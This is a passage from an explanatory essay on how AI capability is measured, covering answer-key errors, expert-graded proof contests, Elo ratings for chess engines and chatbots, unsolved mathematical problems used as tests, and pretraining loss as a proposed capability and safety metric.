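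If the whole key has errors at that rate, the exam's ceiling is about 82%. The organisers probably made such errors more common by accepting only questions that leading models failed, because a model nearly always "fails" a question with a wrong key. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can answer 70% of the other 950. The filter accepts 285 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 15% of the exam is faulty. If better models can answer 90% of the sound questions, the filter accepts only 95 sound questions, and the faulty share rises to 34%. An exam built this way gets a worse key as models improve, unless people check the answers much more carefully.

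Models can help check the answer key. When several strong systems agree on an answer that differs from the key, a specialist should recheck the question. But reviewing only those questions makes the revised scores slightly too high, because it corrects errors that lowered the models' scores and leaves those that raised them.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a number or another object that a program can compare with the key. The program cannot detect a mistake by the problem's author, and it gives full marks to a correct answer reached by a bad argument. The best models solved under 2% of the problems in November 2024. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of those outside the hardest tier.

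In 2025 Epoch gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of mathematicians and students, about forty people in all, who had four and a half hours. The average team solved 19%, and the teams combined solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%. Each author could presumably solve their own problem, so "human level" on this exam could mean 19%, 35% or 100%.

The First Proof project has specialists mark whole proofs. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty reviewers then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to mark the anonymised solutions. They deducted marks for wrong answers so that leaving a problem blank would score better than bluffing.

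The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems at a cost of $1,888. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven on its own for $36. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. With so few problems, nine correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and a better system could solve only one more. The reviewers also judged citations and exposition, which an answer key doesn't cover. They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative average marks for exposition. This is the most informative kind of expert exam, but it took thirty specialists to mark at most fifty solutions, and they could do so only because they could still follow the proofs.

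### Ratings from contests

A contest needs no answer key, because the rules decide who won. Chess players use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The gap between two ratings gives the score to expect from a game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 2800 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, against a player rated 2600. If draws were impossible, this would be a 76% chance of winning. After the game, each rating changes in proportion to the difference between the player's actual and expected scores. With a step size of 10, the stronger player gains 2.4 points for a win, loses 2.6 for a draw and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

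The Elo formula is the Rasch formula in other units, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. One Rasch unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. Unlike a test with a fixed set of questions, the contest gets harder whenever a stronger player joins, so ratings can keep rising after no humans are left in it.

In chess, AI systems have surpassed the best human experts. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014, while the best chess engines are rated about 3600 on engine testers' lists. If these ratings are taken at face value, Carlsen's expected score against such an engine is 1.6%, or about three draws in a hundred games.

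Nobody has tested that figure. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to the engine Deep Fritz in 2006 without winning a game, and top players have had little reason to play engines in serious matches on equal terms since. Engines now get their ratings almost entirely from games against other engines. These ratings are connected to human ratings only through old games and a long chain of engines that each played slightly weaker ones. An error anywhere in the chain shifts every rating above it, as an error in model Y's scores shifted model Z in the benchmark example. The engines are certainly far stronger than Carlsen, but the gap may not be 718 points.

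Measuring the gap between two top engines is also difficult. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and the best engines seldom make a losing mistake from the normal starting position. If engine A wins 2 of 100 games against engine B and draws the rest, its 51% score corresponds to a rating gap of only 7 points. A cannot win a game in which B makes no losing mistake, however much A improves, so the draws create a ceiling effect.

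Engine tournaments get around this by starting games from openings that favor one side. Each pair of engines plays an opening twice and swaps sides, so neither has an overall advantage. Suppose A and B play 50 such pairs of games. In 20 of them, A wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, and they split the points evenly in the other 30. A now scores 60 out of 100, which gives a rating gap of 70 points, ten times as large as before with the same engines. Like test questions, the openings should leave the result in doubt. If they are too lopsided, the favored side always wins, every pair ends level, and the gap disappears again.

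The size of a gap at the top of the scale therefore depends partly on which openings the organisers pick. Their choice also changes what the contest measures, because a strong engine would rarely reach some of these positions on its own.

Researchers can rate language models in the same way if someone decides which of two answers is better. The website Arena asks its visitors to do this without telling them which models wrote the answers. The formula still works, but a voter decides the winner instead of the rules of chess. If both answers look excellent to the voter, the vote depends on style or chance, so the voter's ability to judge the answers sets the ceiling. This is a serious limit for legal or strategic advice, where the better of two recommendations may become clear only years later, if at all.

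### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem can serve as a test question as long as people or programs can recognise a correct answer. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, held that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can always undo it. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample that he said Claude Fable 5 had found. Mathematicians had looked for a proof or a counterexample for decades, but checking this one only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two particular points to the same place.

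Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects unsolved math problems whose solutions a program can check. Other problems require a long proof, which a proof assistant such as Lean can check if someone writes it in a formal language. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine the same products, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. Those minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs establish that no such shortcut exists for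 the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

No mathematician had solved this problem, so it had no human ceiling. But nobody knew beforehand how hard it was, and item response theory cannot estimate the difficulty of a question that everyone has failed. The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of difficulty, since it also depends on how many people have tried and whether they tried the right methods.

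The problem can also be used only once. A model trained after November 2026 may have read the proofs, so a correct answer from it would be little evidence of its ability. Two companies released proofs on the same day, so the problem doesn't show which has the stronger model. It places both models above a level of ability whose position on any scale is unknown.

Three days earlier, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A Lean version of the proof followed and took under 48 hours to check, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not decided who should receive the prize because its rules predate AI. Using the proof to measure Claude raises a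 similar problem, because Lean can confirm that the proof is correct but cannot show how much the mathematician and the models each contributed.

Announced solutions are also weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator". Companies tend to announce successes, often without saying how many problems the system tried, what the attempts cost or how much help people gave. Parts of a solution may already have been in the literature, and different models rarely get the same problems.

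OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and disclosed how many problems it had tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an internal model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Neither figure is much use for comparing models unless others try the same problems.

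Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark to allow such comparisons. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of the 652 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Each AI system had to prove or disprove them in Lean, without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none.

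These scores show a floor effect. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. If two equally good systems solved two problems between them, one of them would solve both about half the time, so the result is hardly evidence that Astra is better than the others. The test should become more informative as systems improve, but each published solution removes a problem from the test for later models, and the easier problems will probably be removed first.

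Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a specialist still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. That is much easier than checking a hundred-page proof. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. By then OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

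Even a large collection of open problems would test only part of what mathematicians do. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and it may take a generation to find out whether they chose well. Outside mathematics, few important questions have answers that a program can check. For example, models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and no proof assistant could have graded that work.

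### Predicting unseen text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no questions. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. In later training, especially reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage.

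*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how pretraining loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model takes the first three words and gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a long text, and lower is better.

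The same number also measures how far the model could compress the text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that better predictions let a program store the text in fewer bits. The table converts the OpenAI losses listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) into bits and into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

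| OpenAI model or level | Loss | Typical probability | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 |

Loss measures how well a model predicts the tokens of a text, so its scale doesn't depend on human performance. A program can score millions of predictions against the text itself, without an expert. Loss can't reach zero, because that would require predicting every token with certainty, and some choices, such as what a programmer names a variable, are partly arbitrary. A ceiling effect would therefore appear near some limit above zero, but nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

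In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to compress a very large amount of text. He wants developers to compare their models' losses and use them in shared safety standards. Developers could agree on common limits and cross each one only once they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

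OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models, tested on company code kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, compared with one year at the later rate. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

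A sudden change in one company's loss doesn't necessarily mean that the whole field has sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, somewhat supports this explanation. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

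Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not start rising faster when the prediction loss of OpenAI's models started falling faster. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Loss doesn't measure this because the model has to predict each token immediately, without reasoning first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over most of that period, OpenAI's best score on the index rose by more than 20 points.

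Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), makes the same objection with Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these examples.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

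GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart, mainly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scores 12 points below o3.

Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, but Ivanov studied a wider group of 19 downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on Epoch's index. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best downloadable models were improving. Loss is therefore a useful measure of one part of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the strongest private models.

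Comparing losses across companies is harder than comparing exam scores. Models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the second has a 25% higher loss per token. Ivanov corrected for this, but Mowshowitz was not sure that OpenAI's chart did. OpenAI and Anthropic also use different private texts, so we can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. Loss is also easy to make worse on purpose. Ivanov notes that even a very capable model has infinite loss on any text containing the letter Z if it never produces that letter.

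Loss also gives very little weight to the decisions a document may depend on. Suppose a 120,000-token report ends with a single token recommending for or against building a dam. If one model gives the actual recommendation a 99% chance, another gives it 50%, and they predict every other token equally well, their average losses differ by about 0.000006. Even the better prediction would show only that the model could predict the author's recommendation. If the author was wrong, a model with better judgment could have a higher loss.
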